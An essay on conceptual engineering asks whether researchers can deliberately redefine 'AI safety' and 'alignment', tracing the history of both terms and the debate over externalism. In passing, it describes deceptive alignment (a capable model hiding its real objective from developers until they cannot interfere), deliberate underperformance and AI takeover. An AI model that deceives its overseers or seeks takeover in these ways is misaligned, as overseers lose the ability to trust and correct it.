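# Whether research communities can deliberately change what alignment terms mean

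## What it would take to change the meaning of a term

Conceptual engineering means assessing and improving words and concepts, instead of only describing them. Philosophers named it, but other people do it too. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, list among the stock examples the astronomers' redefinition of "planet" in 2006 and the public dispute over "marriage". In artificial intelligence (AI) research, "AI safety" is, roughly, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, and "alignment" is the effort to make them pursue what people want of them. Researchers disagree about how much each term covers, and some would like to end the disagreement by giving the terms better meanings.

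Koch and colleagues explain that a philosopher who says state-sponsored cyberattacks are acts of war could be reporting how people already think of war, making a claim about what war really is, or proposing which concept of war people ought to have. Only the proposal is conceptual engineering, and it can be a good proposal even if nobody yet uses the word that way.

Writers usually credit the term "conceptual engineering" to Simon Blackburn, who used it in 1999. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, instead credits Richard Creath, who described the logician Rudolf Carnap as a conceptual engineer in 1990. Carnap himself had written of "linguistic engineering". Chalmers says conceptual engineers design, implement and evaluate concepts much as other engineers design, build and evaluate bridges. He counts building new concepts as conceptual engineering,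 as well as repairing old ones. Most of the literature is about repair, especially what Fischer (2020) calls natural language re-engineering, the attempt to give a new meaning to a word that already has an established use.

### The implementation problem

After someone works out a better meaning for a word, they still have to get people to use the word that way. The difficulty of doing this is called the implementation problem. Nobody in the debate denies that meanings change. Koch and colleagues note that "fish" perhaps still covered whales in the seventeenth century. The dispute is about whether people can change a meaning deliberately, and whether anyone can say in advance how to do it.

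Chalmers divides implementation into three steps. The engineer has to use the word in the new way herself, which already takes some discipline. She then has to get other people to do the same, and the word's meaning has to change to match its use. The last step might fail if semantic externalism is right. On that view, what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as experts and history, so the meaning might stay the same even if everyone's habits changed. Chalmers doubts that this matters much. If everyone applies "marriage" to same-sex couples, a hidden historical link to the older meaning makes little practical difference. He finds the second step the hardest. He has occasionally got people to use a phrase his way, mostly technical terms in small academic communities, and he says that such attempts fail much more often than they succeed. This is one philosopher's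 recollection, not a count, but it is a more useful guide to the odds than a proof that success is possible.

### Standing meaning, speaker-meaning and stipulation

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "meaning" for different things. Standing meaning, which most philosophers call "semantic meaning", is what a word means in a language or community, whatever one speaker intends by it. Speaker-meaning is what a particular speaker intends to convey by a word on a particular occasion. If someone steps into a downpour and says "lovely weather", the standing meaning of her words is praise, but she means them as a complaint. Her companion understands her, and the standing meaning of "lovely" doesn't change.

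To stipulate a meaning is to announce that one will use a word in a stated sense from then on. Stipulation belongs with speaker-meaning, since it tells an audience what the speaker will intend. Koch and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Mark Pinder, in which a soccer pundit describes the sort of fan who never plays but watches every match and knows all the numbers, and says "I call her a statistician". The audience understands him without trouble for the rest of the broadcast, while "statistician" keeps its usual meaning elsewhere.

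Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, argues that conceptual engineers face a dilemma. They don't know how to change a term's standing meaning, and changing only what they themselves mean by it is trivial and of very little value as a method of philosophy. Matsui (2024), in *Local Conceptual Engineering in a Linguistic Subgroup and the Implementation Problem*, spells out the argument for the first claim, that stipulating a new meaning isn't enough to change the standing one and we don't know what else it would take. Matsui thinks the dilemma gets its force from setting the standard for success either too high, by requiring a whole language to change, or too low, by requiring only that one listener understand what the speaker means.

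### Four ways to implement a meaning

The philosopher Sigurd Jorem accepts that people largely cannot change what a word like "cause" means in English, but he denies that conceptual engineers have to. He describes four ways of implementing a new meaning, which he calls Standing Meaning, Meaning Modulation, Speaker-Meaning and Different Language. In his view, the implementation problem would be worth worrying about only if each of the four were either infeasible or not worth pursuing, and he argues that some are both feasible and worth pursuing.

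Suppose a research group wants "this model is aligned" to mean only that the model (a trained AI system) is trying to do what its operator (the person or company that runs it) wants. Researchers call this property intent alignment. Under this definition, a model that carries out a telephone scam exactly as its operator asks is aligned, and so is a model that tries to book its operator's flight but picks the wrong day. Someone who expects an aligned model to behave decently would not call the first one aligned, and someone who expects it to get good results would not call the second one aligned.

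The group already has the concept, since it can say "trying to do what its operator wants", but it wants the word to express it. Already having the concept seems to be normal. *Conceptual engineering and conceptual innovation* (2024) argues that conceptual engineering, as people practise it, surprisingly does not appear to involve new concepts.

To change the standing meaning of "aligned", a group must change what the word means in the common language. This is a demanding standard, because even a journalist who had never heard of the group would then be misusing the word, and saying something false, if she wrote that the scam model is not aligned. Announcing a definition does not bring this about. Steffen Koch gives the best-known account of what might. He holds that groups have "collective long-range control" over meanings, in the sense that if enough speakers use a word in a new way for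 long enough, its meaning eventually shifts. Matsui remarks that Koch's critics accept that this shows how deliberate change is possible but object that it does not show how such change is feasible. Koslow (2022), in *Meaning change and changing meaning*, also holds that changes in a word's use can change its meaning, within empirical limits that philosophers have tended to overlook.

**Meaning Modulation.** Words often leave something open, and listeners fill it in from the setting. "He drinks" usually means that he drinks alcohol, though the verb doesn't require it. (Philosophers disagree about how this works, and some doubt that words have a fixed standing meaning for the setting to adjust.) "Aligned" looks like a good candidate for modulation because the bare word doesn't settle with whom the model is aligned, or whether trying is enough. If the group succeeded, an engineer could say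 of the scam model in a meeting, "it's perfectly aligned, that's the problem", and her colleagues would take the word in the narrow sense without a reminder. Outside those meetings, the word would be as open as before. Matsui mentions the related idea of "microlanguages", which the philosopher Peter Ludlow describes as short-lived and built by speakers in each conversation.

A research group can change what it means by "aligned" by stating at the start of its paper that it will use the word to mean "trying to do what the operator wants", and keeping to that. Pinder (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning*, argues that conceptual engineering is best understood at this level of speaker-meaning. On his conditions, as Matsui reports them, the speaker must make the new meaning explicit, actually mean it, and present it as a good thing to mean by the word.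 The attempt succeeds if the hearer interprets her accordingly, even if the hearer is a reviewer who thinks the definition foolish and goes back to her own use of "aligned" the same afternoon. Matsui objects that the change doesn't have to last, since the hearer need not accept the new meaning and the speaker need not stick with it. Pinder can reply that some projects are hard because they have a wide scope and need many people to take part. Matsui thinks this misses the point, because even a wide project could succeed on these terms without any lasting change.

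**Different Language.** The group stops trying to change the common word and speaks a variety of English in which "aligned" has the narrow sense. Matsui's account of dialects is the best guide to what that involves. Botanists apply "fruit" to tomatoes, cucumbers and pumpkins, while most English speakers don't. That isn't a failure by the botanists, who needed the word for classifying plants and may never have wanted to change everyday usage. The philosopher Tyler Burge allowed for such cases when he wrote of a speaker "self-consciously opting out" of the wider community's conventions. This option differs from a stipulation because the meaning becomes a convention, which members can get wrong. If a doctoral student joined the group and said that the scam model isn't aligned, her colleagues would tell her she had misused the word, without citing a paper's definition. She could still use the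 ordinary sense with her parents.

The last option also shows that Standing Meaning has no sharp border. Pinder seems to suggest that standing meaning is relative to a community, which can be small. If so, a dialect is standing meaning on a smaller scale. Matsui stays neutral on that question and treats the possibilities as stages of one process. At first, everyone shares the old convention. Then somebody uses the word in a new way, or proposes to, and others imitate her. The new use becomes a convention within a subgroup and finally spreads to everybody. A campaign that stalls at the subgroup has still achieved something. In Matsui's example, disability activists can use "disability" to name what an impairment and a badly arranged society produce together, and people who talk that way can explain their situation to each other whether or not the rest of the country follows. A later campaign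 can also start from the subgroup's usage, which is easier than starting from nothing.

### Whose uptake counts

Uptake is the extent to which people use a proposed word or meaning, and it matters which people use it. The group that wants the narrow sense of "aligned" might be content if its own members adopt it, or it might want all machine-learning researchers to do so. It might also want officials and the public to understand the word that way, because officials will write rules about aligned models and the public will decide whether to trust them. Whether a community can change the meaning therefore depends on both the option and the audience, roughly as follows.

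| | The group itself | All machine-learning researchers | Officials and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing Meaning** | Only if so few people count as a community with a standing meaning of its own | Possible over years, if authors, teachers and reviewers shift together | Hardest: a vast number of speakers and nobody to coordinate them |
| **Meaning Modulation** | Yes, one conversation at a time | Yes at a specialist workshop; shaky in an abstract that strangers read | Unreliable, because listeners lack the setting that would narrow the word |
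| **Speaker-Meaning** | Yes, by announcement | Yes for those who read the definition; their own usage may not change | Only where the definition travels with the word, as it does inside a statute |
| **Different Language** | Yes, once newcomers learn the usage as a matter of course | Possible, on the model of "fruit", if rival laboratories share the convention | Beside the point: outsiders keep their own sense, and somebody has to translate |

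Changing a term's meaning is easiest in a small field, but it is hard even there. Chalmers imagines a field of perhaps fifty people, many of them in the room, and says that a speaker who wants to change how they use a term has a chance, but not a big one. Larger communities include more people who want something else from the word. *Rational conceptual conflict and the implementation problem* treats this as a separate difficulty, because in many of the settings where engineers most want to change a concept, other people have an incentive to get in their way. A company that sells its model as "aligned" would gain from the narrow sense, which sets a lower standard for the model. A campaigner who wants AI companies to answer for the harm their products do would lose by it, even though both understand the proposal.

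Whether a feasible change in meaning is worthwhile depends on the group's goal. If the group only needs to write clear papers about why models disobey, it is enough for its own members to adopt the new meaning, which takes little effort. If it hopes that a future rule requiring "aligned" models will be a rule about intent, adoption within its own seminar is nearly useless and may even do harm. "Aligned" implies approval, so an official who hears an expert call the scam model aligned may feel reassured, even though the statement is true in the group's sense of the word. *Conceptual engineering and the dynamics of linguistic intervention* warns more generally that attempts to implement a concept can produce outcomes directly counter to the engineers' goals.

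### Where the positions divide

The main positions on who can change the meaning of such terms differ largely because they have different pairings of these in view. Herman Cappelen, whose 2018 book *Fixing Language* shaped the recent debate, holds that the factors that determine meaning are too messy for anyone to grasp and lie outside our control, which rules out deliberate success in most of the Standing Meaning row. Others think specialists can define terms for themselves, as the botanists did, without anyone else's agreement. Some want to keep a word like "alignment" and improve it by what Carnap called explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that does the same work better, provided the new concept still addresses the original question (topic continuity). Those who think a word is already spoiled would replace it with a new one, which Chalmers judges perhaps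 somewhat easier, though still not easy. Some are suspicious of redefinition and see it as a form of persuasion that changes what "aligned" describes but keeps the approval the word carries. Others look to law and standards. In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2022) argue that people can control how much control they have over conceptual change, that some domains need an institution with the power to enforce a common technical vocabulary, and that there are liberal and democratic reasons for making such changes hard everywhere else.

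## How "AI safety" and "alignment" came to have several meanings

Researchers began to use "AI safety" and "alignment" widely in the mid-2010s. A small community was already working on how to stop a future AI system, far more capable than people, from acting against them, and it wanted a better name for this problem. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace the worry about such systems to Alan Turing, who in 1951 imagined thinking machines that would surpass human powers and take control. They find only scattered attention to it before the 2000s.

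The community's early name for its work was "Friendly AI". In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defined this as the study of how to ensure that AI systems that make plans in the real world benefit humans and don't harm them. The definition was about what a system does, whatever the reason, so it included systems that behave well because their builders limited their abilities or sealed them off from the outside world. The word "friendly", however, suggests a machine with kind motives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered "the control problem" instead, but some people disliked that name too, because it sounded as if the machine were already going wrong and somebody had to fight it.

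### "AI safety" after 2015

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and longtime member of this community, dates the adoption of "AI safety" to about 2015. He sees it as an effort to make work on existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future, look legitimate. He calls work to reduce this risk "x-safety". "Safety" could also cover ordinary engineering, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, so a researcher could work on it without mentioning extinction. His example is the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He thinks the effort partly succeeded. If he is right, the community broadened the term on purpose, but this is one participant's reading of his colleagues' motives, and he doesn't say who made the decision.

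People also began to speak of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. The short-term label covered both preventing car crashes and what most people now call AI ethics, which deals with matters such as fairness and accountability, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other. Krueger objects that these labels presupposed that existential risk was far off.

The broad sense then caught on with researchers who didn't have extinction in mind. Krueger was a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the AI Security Institute. Yarin Gal, who held the same post, described his work as AI safety but not as AI existential safety. By then, people in Krueger's community had popularised "AI existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety", that is, its broadening beyond what its first users meant. Some of the same community had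 thought the broadening useful a few years before.

Other shifts seem to have been unplanned. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk. More recently, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", which reverses that distinction. Krueger also describes a hostile change, saying that the Trump administration and technology interests have tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" so that they can dismiss concerns about unemployment, autonomous weapons and extinction. He thinks early work on language models made this easier because so much of it dealt with racial and gender bias.

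### What engineers meant by "safety"

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts its history from safety science, which deals with hazards in such things as aircraft and power stations, rather than from Friendly AI. Safety science usually defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Since nobody can remove all risk, somebody has to judge how much is acceptable for a particular system in a particular use. Only harms to human health, property and the environment count. Harm to health mostly means death, injury and severe psychological damage, though safety engineers also study overload, as when a pilot reacts late because the cockpit display is too crowded. Industrial standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, are based on this conception.

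Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has undergone concept creep since people began to apply it to AI. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced that term in 2016 for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. One of his examples is bullying, a word researchers used in the 1970s for intentional, repeated aggression among children against someone less powerful. The concept crept vertically as people extended it to milder cases, such as a single or unintended act, and horizontally as they extended it to new kinds of cases, such as adults shunning a colleague or intimidation online.

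In AI, Fearnley and Habli find two large horizontal additions, systemic injustice and existential risk. Systemic injustice includes hiring or lending systems that unfairly disadvantage people because of their race or gender, and machine-written propaganda that weakens trust in democratic institutions. The discussion paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias, fairness and labour market disruption among its concerns, alongside misuse and loss of control. The vertical creep is mostly in what counts as harm to health. Safety researchers now worry about low mood, emotional dependence on chatbots and compulsive use of social media, none of which the older standards would have treated as a safety failure. Some researchers have proposed including a mental health benchmark in safety assessments of language models.

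Some people argued openly for a broader meaning of "AI safety". In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, urged the government to adopt an "expansive" definition covering the variety of harms AI systems cause. The same year, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in *Science* that making advanced AI safe also means reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. Others objected. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent workplace discrimination.

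Still, Fearnley and Habli think the technology is the main cause of the creep. A system that converses, adapts to its user and reaches millions of people can do kinds of damage that older machines could not, and people have stretched "safety" to cover that damage. This explanation attributes less of the change to anyone's intentions than Krueger's does, but the two are compatible, since a campaign for a broader term is more likely to succeed when there are new harms for the term to cover.

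The two histories disagree about which meaning came first. Krueger says the people who adopted "AI safety" were thinking about extinction, and that self-driving cars were added later. Fearnley and Habli treat extinction as the addition, because they start from what engineers meant by "safety" rather than what the first people to talk of "AI safety" meant. Both accounts can be true of their own communities. But the disagreement weakens the case for creep, because some of what looks like one concept widening may be two groups that had always used the word differently coming into contact. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they compare safety in general with AI safety, as well as earlier usage with later. Separating the two effects would mean following one community's usage over time, perhaps by counting, but they argue from examples.

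They decline to say whether the creep is good or bad overall. One benefit they see is in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. When "safety" may mean several things, the developer has to spell out which harms the argument covers. But they also find that the field keeps quarrelling over its scope.

### How MIRI and Stuart Russell came to share a word

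The origin of "alignment" is better documented, because several of the people who chose the word have described how they did it. The phrase "value alignment" appeared in a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, which hardly anybody cited. davidad, answering the question *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces the current use to "the value alignment problem", a phrase in an essay the computer scientist Stuart Russell published in November 2014. Rob Bensinger of MIRI started using it, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who blogged about the problem, was using it by 2016.

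Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. People at MIRI remember Russell suggesting the word to them in conversation, although Russell, when asked at an event, said he had not coined the name.

MIRI changed the name deliberately, as one of its members explained in a 2024 online discussion, *Paul Christiano named as US AI Safety Institute Head of AI*. MIRI had always meant "Friendly AI research" to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful systems safe and controllable, but the name suggested that the problem was only how to give a machine good values. MIRI wanted a neutral word that implied less, and it coordinated with Russell to introduce one.

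Russell and MIRI did not coordinate on what "alignment" meant. Russell understood it, like "Friendly AI", to be about giving a system good goals that defer to humans. MIRI used it to mean the whole job of getting good results from powerful AI, including by limiting what a system can do. The disagreement came to light only gradually, after both had started using the word in public. The MIRI member says that MIRI "apparently failed to communicate and coordinate with Russell", which left the field with "a messy patchwork of different definitions".

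MIRI's usage also changed. In its December 2014 agenda, MIRI called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. In a new agenda in July 2016, it used "aligned" as shorthand for aligned with the interests of the operators. The two definitions conflict when the operators want something harmful, as with the telephone scam in the previous section.

A second attempt at agreement went much the same way. Bensinger wrote to about a dozen people who often used "AI alignment" and suggested that they treat it as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem". Christiano had been calling the problem "AI control". He says he had no strong feelings about terminology, so he went along with the others on the thread. Bensinger later explained that he had meant only the part of Bostrom's problem about whether an AI system serves the people who built it, not the problems those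 people have with one another. In 2018, Christiano published his own definition of alignment, the narrow one that the previous section called intent alignment. Some colleagues blame him for redefining a broad word. He replies that MIRI had often used it narrowly too, and points to its 2014 definition, which was about a system's goals.

The effort succeeded in getting people to use the word. davidad thinks "AI alignment" took off in 2018, when Rohin Shah used it in his newsletter in April and a new online forum put it in its name in July. Wikipedia's editors changed the label "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. davidad also thinks nearly every current use of "AI alignment", including at OpenAI and DeepMind, descends at least partly from MIRI's. Russell, meanwhile, went on to call the problem "provably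 beneficial AI" and then "the problem of control".

A few people deliberately introduced the word "alignment", and it spread to most of the field. They never agreed on what it meant, even among the dozen or so who were writing to each other about it. *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Bensinger as later saying that he still thought it a good term for the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI, though an imperfect one because it collides with Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment".

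### Alignment as a way of training chat models

Until the end of the 2010s, most machine-learning researchers did not find the term "alignment" useful. Many doubted that the problem was real, or thought it silly to talk about an AI system's intentions. Krueger says in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that this changed with GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT.

GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of internet text, and it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" could type a short list pairing "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", followed by "apple" and a blank, which GPT-3 would normally fill with "pomme". The model could already translate, and developers used further training, or fine-tuning, to get it to do so on request. A problem that looked like the one x-safety researchers had worried about for years had become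 a practical matter of making a product usable.

In 2022, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, described language models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users". Jha and colleagues consider this the best-known statement of a new usage, in which a model is aligned if its observable behaviour is what its users or developers want. According to Krueger, researchers had begun to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want, when it had meant getting them to want to do it. A model that gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one is misaligned in the new sense but not in the old one.

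Nobody seems to have set out to make this change. Researchers kept the word while their work changed, and OpenAI already had a team with "alignment" in its name, which may have contributed. People already used the word loosely before GPT-3. Krueger recalls people using it for the community worried about extinction, for any technical work that might prevent extinction, and for the specific problem of building a system one could safely trust with power.

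Krueger thinks the looseness does harm because it always makes the situation sound better than it is. When a company says that its model is "very aligned", it usually means that the model seems to its staff to behave as intended. A listener may think that someone has verified this, which is a separate problem that Krueger calls assurance and considers potentially much harder. Or the listener may think that the model shares human values well enough for people to give it real control. Krueger bases his argument on what he has heard colleagues and companies say, and he doesn't measure how often listeners are misled.

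### Three current senses of "alignment"

"Aligned" describes a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should be able to say what is being aligned, and to what. Jha and colleagues sort the present uses by the answers to these two questions, and find three main ones.

| Sense | What is being aligned | Aligned to what | A system is misaligned if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task Reliability** | Behaviour that developers can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions | Its output falls short of the most competent output possible |
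| **Social Judiciousness** | Deployed systems, in the settings where people use them | A moral or social standard from outside | It creates, perpetuates or worsens an undesirable social trend |
| **Takeover Avoidance** | Whatever a future, highly capable system optimises for | Targets that don't involve a takeover | It optimises for undesirable effects in the real world |

Task Reliability covers most of what developers do when they fine-tune a model, such as teaching a language model to follow instructions, getting a vision model to describe pictures accurately, or reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Jha and colleagues classify the InstructGPT usage as a subtype of Task Reliability.

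Social Judiciousness applies alignment to the people and institutions around a model as well as to the model itself. In this sense, a recommendation system may maximise clicks exactly as its designers wanted and still be misaligned, because it encourages addiction or polarises its users. The cause may be gaps in the training data, such as too few dark-skinned faces for a facial recognition system, or powerful people who use a competent system to manipulate others.

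Takeover Avoidance comes from the community that first used "AI alignment". Its members worry that a system's real objective may differ from the one its developers specified. If the system is smarter than its developers, it has a reason to hide that objective until nobody can interfere. Researchers call this "deceptive alignment", and it makes good behaviour in testing weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an ordinary machine.

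The two models from the previous section show how the three senses differ. The model that tries to book a flight but picks the wrong day fails at Task Reliability, and the other two senses barely apply to it. The model that carries out a telephone scam as its operator asked clearly fails at Social Judiciousness, because fraud is an undesirable social effect however well the model does the work. Whether it also fails at Takeover Avoidance is less clear. Read literally, the definition counts the scam model as misaligned because it is optimising for a bad effect in the real world. But that makes the definition broader than the concern it is supposed to express, since people who worry about takeover are not thinking chiefly of telephone fraud.

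Jha and colleagues argue that the senses compete, because progress on one can set back another. Reducing hallucinations improves Task Reliability, and also Social Judiciousness if it reduces misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may object, since a system with a more accurate picture of its own situation could be better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues leave it to later experiments to find out how often this possible conflict occurs. They also accept that some techniques, such as filtering the training data, can serve both Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance with little loss of Task Reliability.

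The classification has gaps as a history of usage. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work on AI takeover, and other academics and industry researchers took it up in the following years. They admit that people who raise the social concerns don't always call them "alignment", so this sense is partly a product of their classification, though it has had an explicit name, "thick alignment", since 2023. Christiano's sense has no row. A model that tries but fails to do what its operator wants is aligned by his definition but misaligned under Task Reliability.

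### Evidence about who uses which sense

Jha and colleagues offer no figures for how common each sense is. They raise this objection and reply that researchers need to separate the concepts before they can count anything. That is fair up to a point, since counting papers that mention "AI alignment" would show how far the term has spread but not what people mean by it. They cite Roytburg and Miller (2025), who found that researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety mostly cite their own side. This shows that there are two fairly separate communities, which probably don't use all their words alike, but citations can't show what either community means by "alignment".

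Arguments among researchers are more direct evidence. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* lists six problems that people call "the Alignment Problem", including avoiding takeover, making an AI system's reasoning intelligible, and ensuring that AI systems don't erode human agency. The 2024 discussion in which the MIRI member explained the choice of "alignment" was initially about the US government putting Christiano in charge of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. One participant thought NIST was a poor home for alignment research. Another asked why anybody was talking about alignment research, since nothing suggested that Christiano would be doing any there.

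The first participant used "alignment research" as a synonym for "AI safety research", so it included the work of METR, an organisation that tests whether AI models can do dangerous things. A researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, normally used it for research into making models that don't deliberately underperform and aren't trying to kill people, which left out the work of both METR and Redwood. The MIRI member used it for research that makes it possible to do ambitious things safely with very capable AI. By that definition, making a system too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators was alignment research, but cutting its computer off from the network might not be. Someone else in the thread thought "alignment" naturally meant having good intentions, and found it sad to use the word for a system that would kill everyone if it could get away with it.

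Only a handful of people took part in the thread, and people who join an argument about terminology probably have strong views about it. But they gave four definitions even though they knew one another's work, and all four belong to what Jha and colleagues count as a single sense, Takeover Avoidance. The Redwood researcher eventually apologised for pressing the point, saying that all the available terms were bad. The MIRI member had given up on a uniform meaning for "AI alignment" and now recommends saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference matters.

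## The view that no one controls meaning

In *Fixing Language*, Herman Cappelen argues that people have very little control over what their words mean, even when they act as a group. He bases this mostly on semantic externalism, which the philosophers Hilary Putnam, Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge made influential in the 1970s. Their examples suggest that nobody can change a meaning just by deciding to, though they weren't writing about deliberate changes of meaning.

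### Water, Gödel and arthritis

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is not H2O. It looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750, when nobody knew the chemistry of either liquid, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about what they called "water". Putnam held that they still meant different things by the word, because each used it for whatever the liquid around him really was. If the man from Earth had travelled to Twin Earth and said that its lakes were full of water, he would have been wrong, even if he wanted the word to cover the new liquid. His word applied to the liquid that people on Earth had been drinking, and he couldn't change what that was made of.

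On Kripke's account, somebody first gives a thing its name, in what he called a "baptism". Other people then pick up the name, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asked what would follow if a man named Schmidt had really found the proof and Gödel had stolen it. People who say "Gödel" would still be talking about the thief, because the chain of speakers leads back to him, even though their one belief about him would be false. Kripke thought that words such as "gold" work in much the same way. This makes it hard for a speaker to change what such a word applies to, because she can't undo the baptism.

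Burge described a patient who has had arthritis in his wrists and fingers for years and knows a good deal about it. He tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for complaints like the one in his thigh. There, his statement would have been true. The only difference is in how other people use the word. The patient relies on experts to fix what it applies to. Philosophers call this deference, and Putnam called a similar arrangement the division of linguistic labour. To make his original statement true, the patient would have had to change how doctors use the word.

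People have different amounts of control over meaning in the three examples. Burge's patient is bound by the doctors' meaning, which the doctors might be able to change, but chemists can't decide what water is made of.

It isn't obvious that these externalist arguments apply to "safety" or "alignment", which have no hidden chemical structure. But Koch (2018), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, points out that Putnam thought his argument held for most nouns, including "pencil" and "bottle", and that Sally Haslanger has extended externalism to social categories. Burge's example is the closest to the AI terms because it requires only a community whose usage a speaker can get wrong.

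### Cappelen's argument

Cappelen thinks that what a word applies to depends on experts, on the history of its use back to its introduction, on patterns of use over time, and on what the world is like. Koch notes that Cappelen assumes this view without arguing for it, and that it is an unusually strong form of externalism. Cappelen extends it to nearly all words and gives speakers' beliefs and wishes a minor role. He thinks every speaker of a language could believe that a word applies to something, want it to, and be ready to use it that way, and still be wrong. In Burge's example, by contrast, the meaning of "arthritis" at least depends on what some people think.

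Cappelen gives a short version of the argument in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, his 2020 reply to critics. Nobody can know all the facts that help fix a word's meaning, and nobody fully knows how those facts combine. Cappelen agrees that this alone doesn't prove that we lack control. But he adds that meaning also depends on a word's history, which nobody can change, and on patterns of use. For an English word, these patterns consist of billions of speech events over very long periods, most of which are out of any one person's reach.

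This argument supports two claims. One is that meaning change is inscrutable, so we can't understand in detail how a particular change comes about. The other is that it is out of our control. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, just as astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't prevent it. Cappelen writes that someone who knew all the relevant facts would still have little control over the process. Suppose a researcher had a complete record of every use of "AI safety" and a formula for working out its meaning from the record. She could calculate how many people would have to change their habits, and for how long, but she would still have to get them to do it.

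Ignorance alone can also take away control. Someone who can turn a safe's dial to any number but doesn't know the combination doesn't control whether the safe opens. Koch accepts something like this, since he thinks a person controls an outcome only if she has some grounds for choosing the action that will bring it about. So a critic who wants to argue that we control meaning has to show both that we can know enough about how meanings change and that we can act on that knowledge.

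Cappelen's most intuitive argument doesn't depend on externalism. He says he is baffled that so many philosophers think we have a high degree of control over English words. English has a vast number of speakers who want inconsistent things from it, and he thinks it would collapse if it were easy to change. Cogburn (2019), in a review also titled *Fixing Language*, adds that we may be glad of the difficulty, because otherwise people with bad intentions could change meanings too. This is a good argument that not everyone who plans to change a meaning can do so, but it doesn't show that a large, well-organised group facing little opposition never can.

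### Why keep trying?

Cappelen still thinks we will and should keep trying to improve our words. He distinguishes working out what ought to be the case from making it so. People develop theories of justice without knowing how to create a just society, and they try to raise children well or lower crime rates in Baltimore without controlling the result.

Koch objects that having no recipe is different from knowing that there can't be one. A theory of justice can guide people who don't yet know how to carry it out, but it's hard to see what use it is if carrying it out is impossible in principle. Even John Rawls, best known for describing an ideally just society, wanted his ideal to be politically possible. In his review of *Fixing Language*, Koch compares meaning change as Cappelen describes it to an earthquake. We can study earthquakes and prepare for them, and what we do may affect whether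 they happen, but it makes no sense to set out to cause one.

In his 2020 reply, Cappelen divides conceptual engineering into assessing words, proposing improvements and implementing the proposals. He says only implementation is out of our control. He also argues that lacking control doesn't mean flailing about, since he isn't flailing about when he lectures, even though he can't control how much his students get out of it.

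The lecture comparison is a better answer to Koch than the comparison with justice, but it weakens the thesis. A lecturer can't decide what her students will learn, but they will usually learn more if she prepares. If researchers' influence over "alignment" is like that, they have a reason to try to change its meaning, and some ways of trying are probably better than others. In the book, Cappelen had written that improving our words "has little to do with our intentional efforts", which would be a strange thing to say about teaching. The milder view is easier to believe, but much closer to what his critics think.

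### Do we know what our words mean?

In *Inscrutability and Its Discontents* (2020), Laura Schroeter and François Schroeter attack the claim about knowledge. They argue that we should reject the idea that what words refer to is radically inscrutable, and that without it, Cappelen's most radical conclusions lose their support. According to Cappelen's reply, they offer him two readings of his claim. On the weaker one, which they call "Unknown Boundaries", the claim is too modest to matter to conceptual engineering. On the stronger one, "Cluelessness", none of our assumptions about what our words represent can amount to knowledge. They think this is false because, although any one of our assumptions about a thing might be wrong, it doesn't follow that they could all be wrong at once. They also argue that if we could never find out what a word refers to, we could never answer questions like "what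 is knowledge?", and the word's reference wouldn't help explain why people use it as they do.

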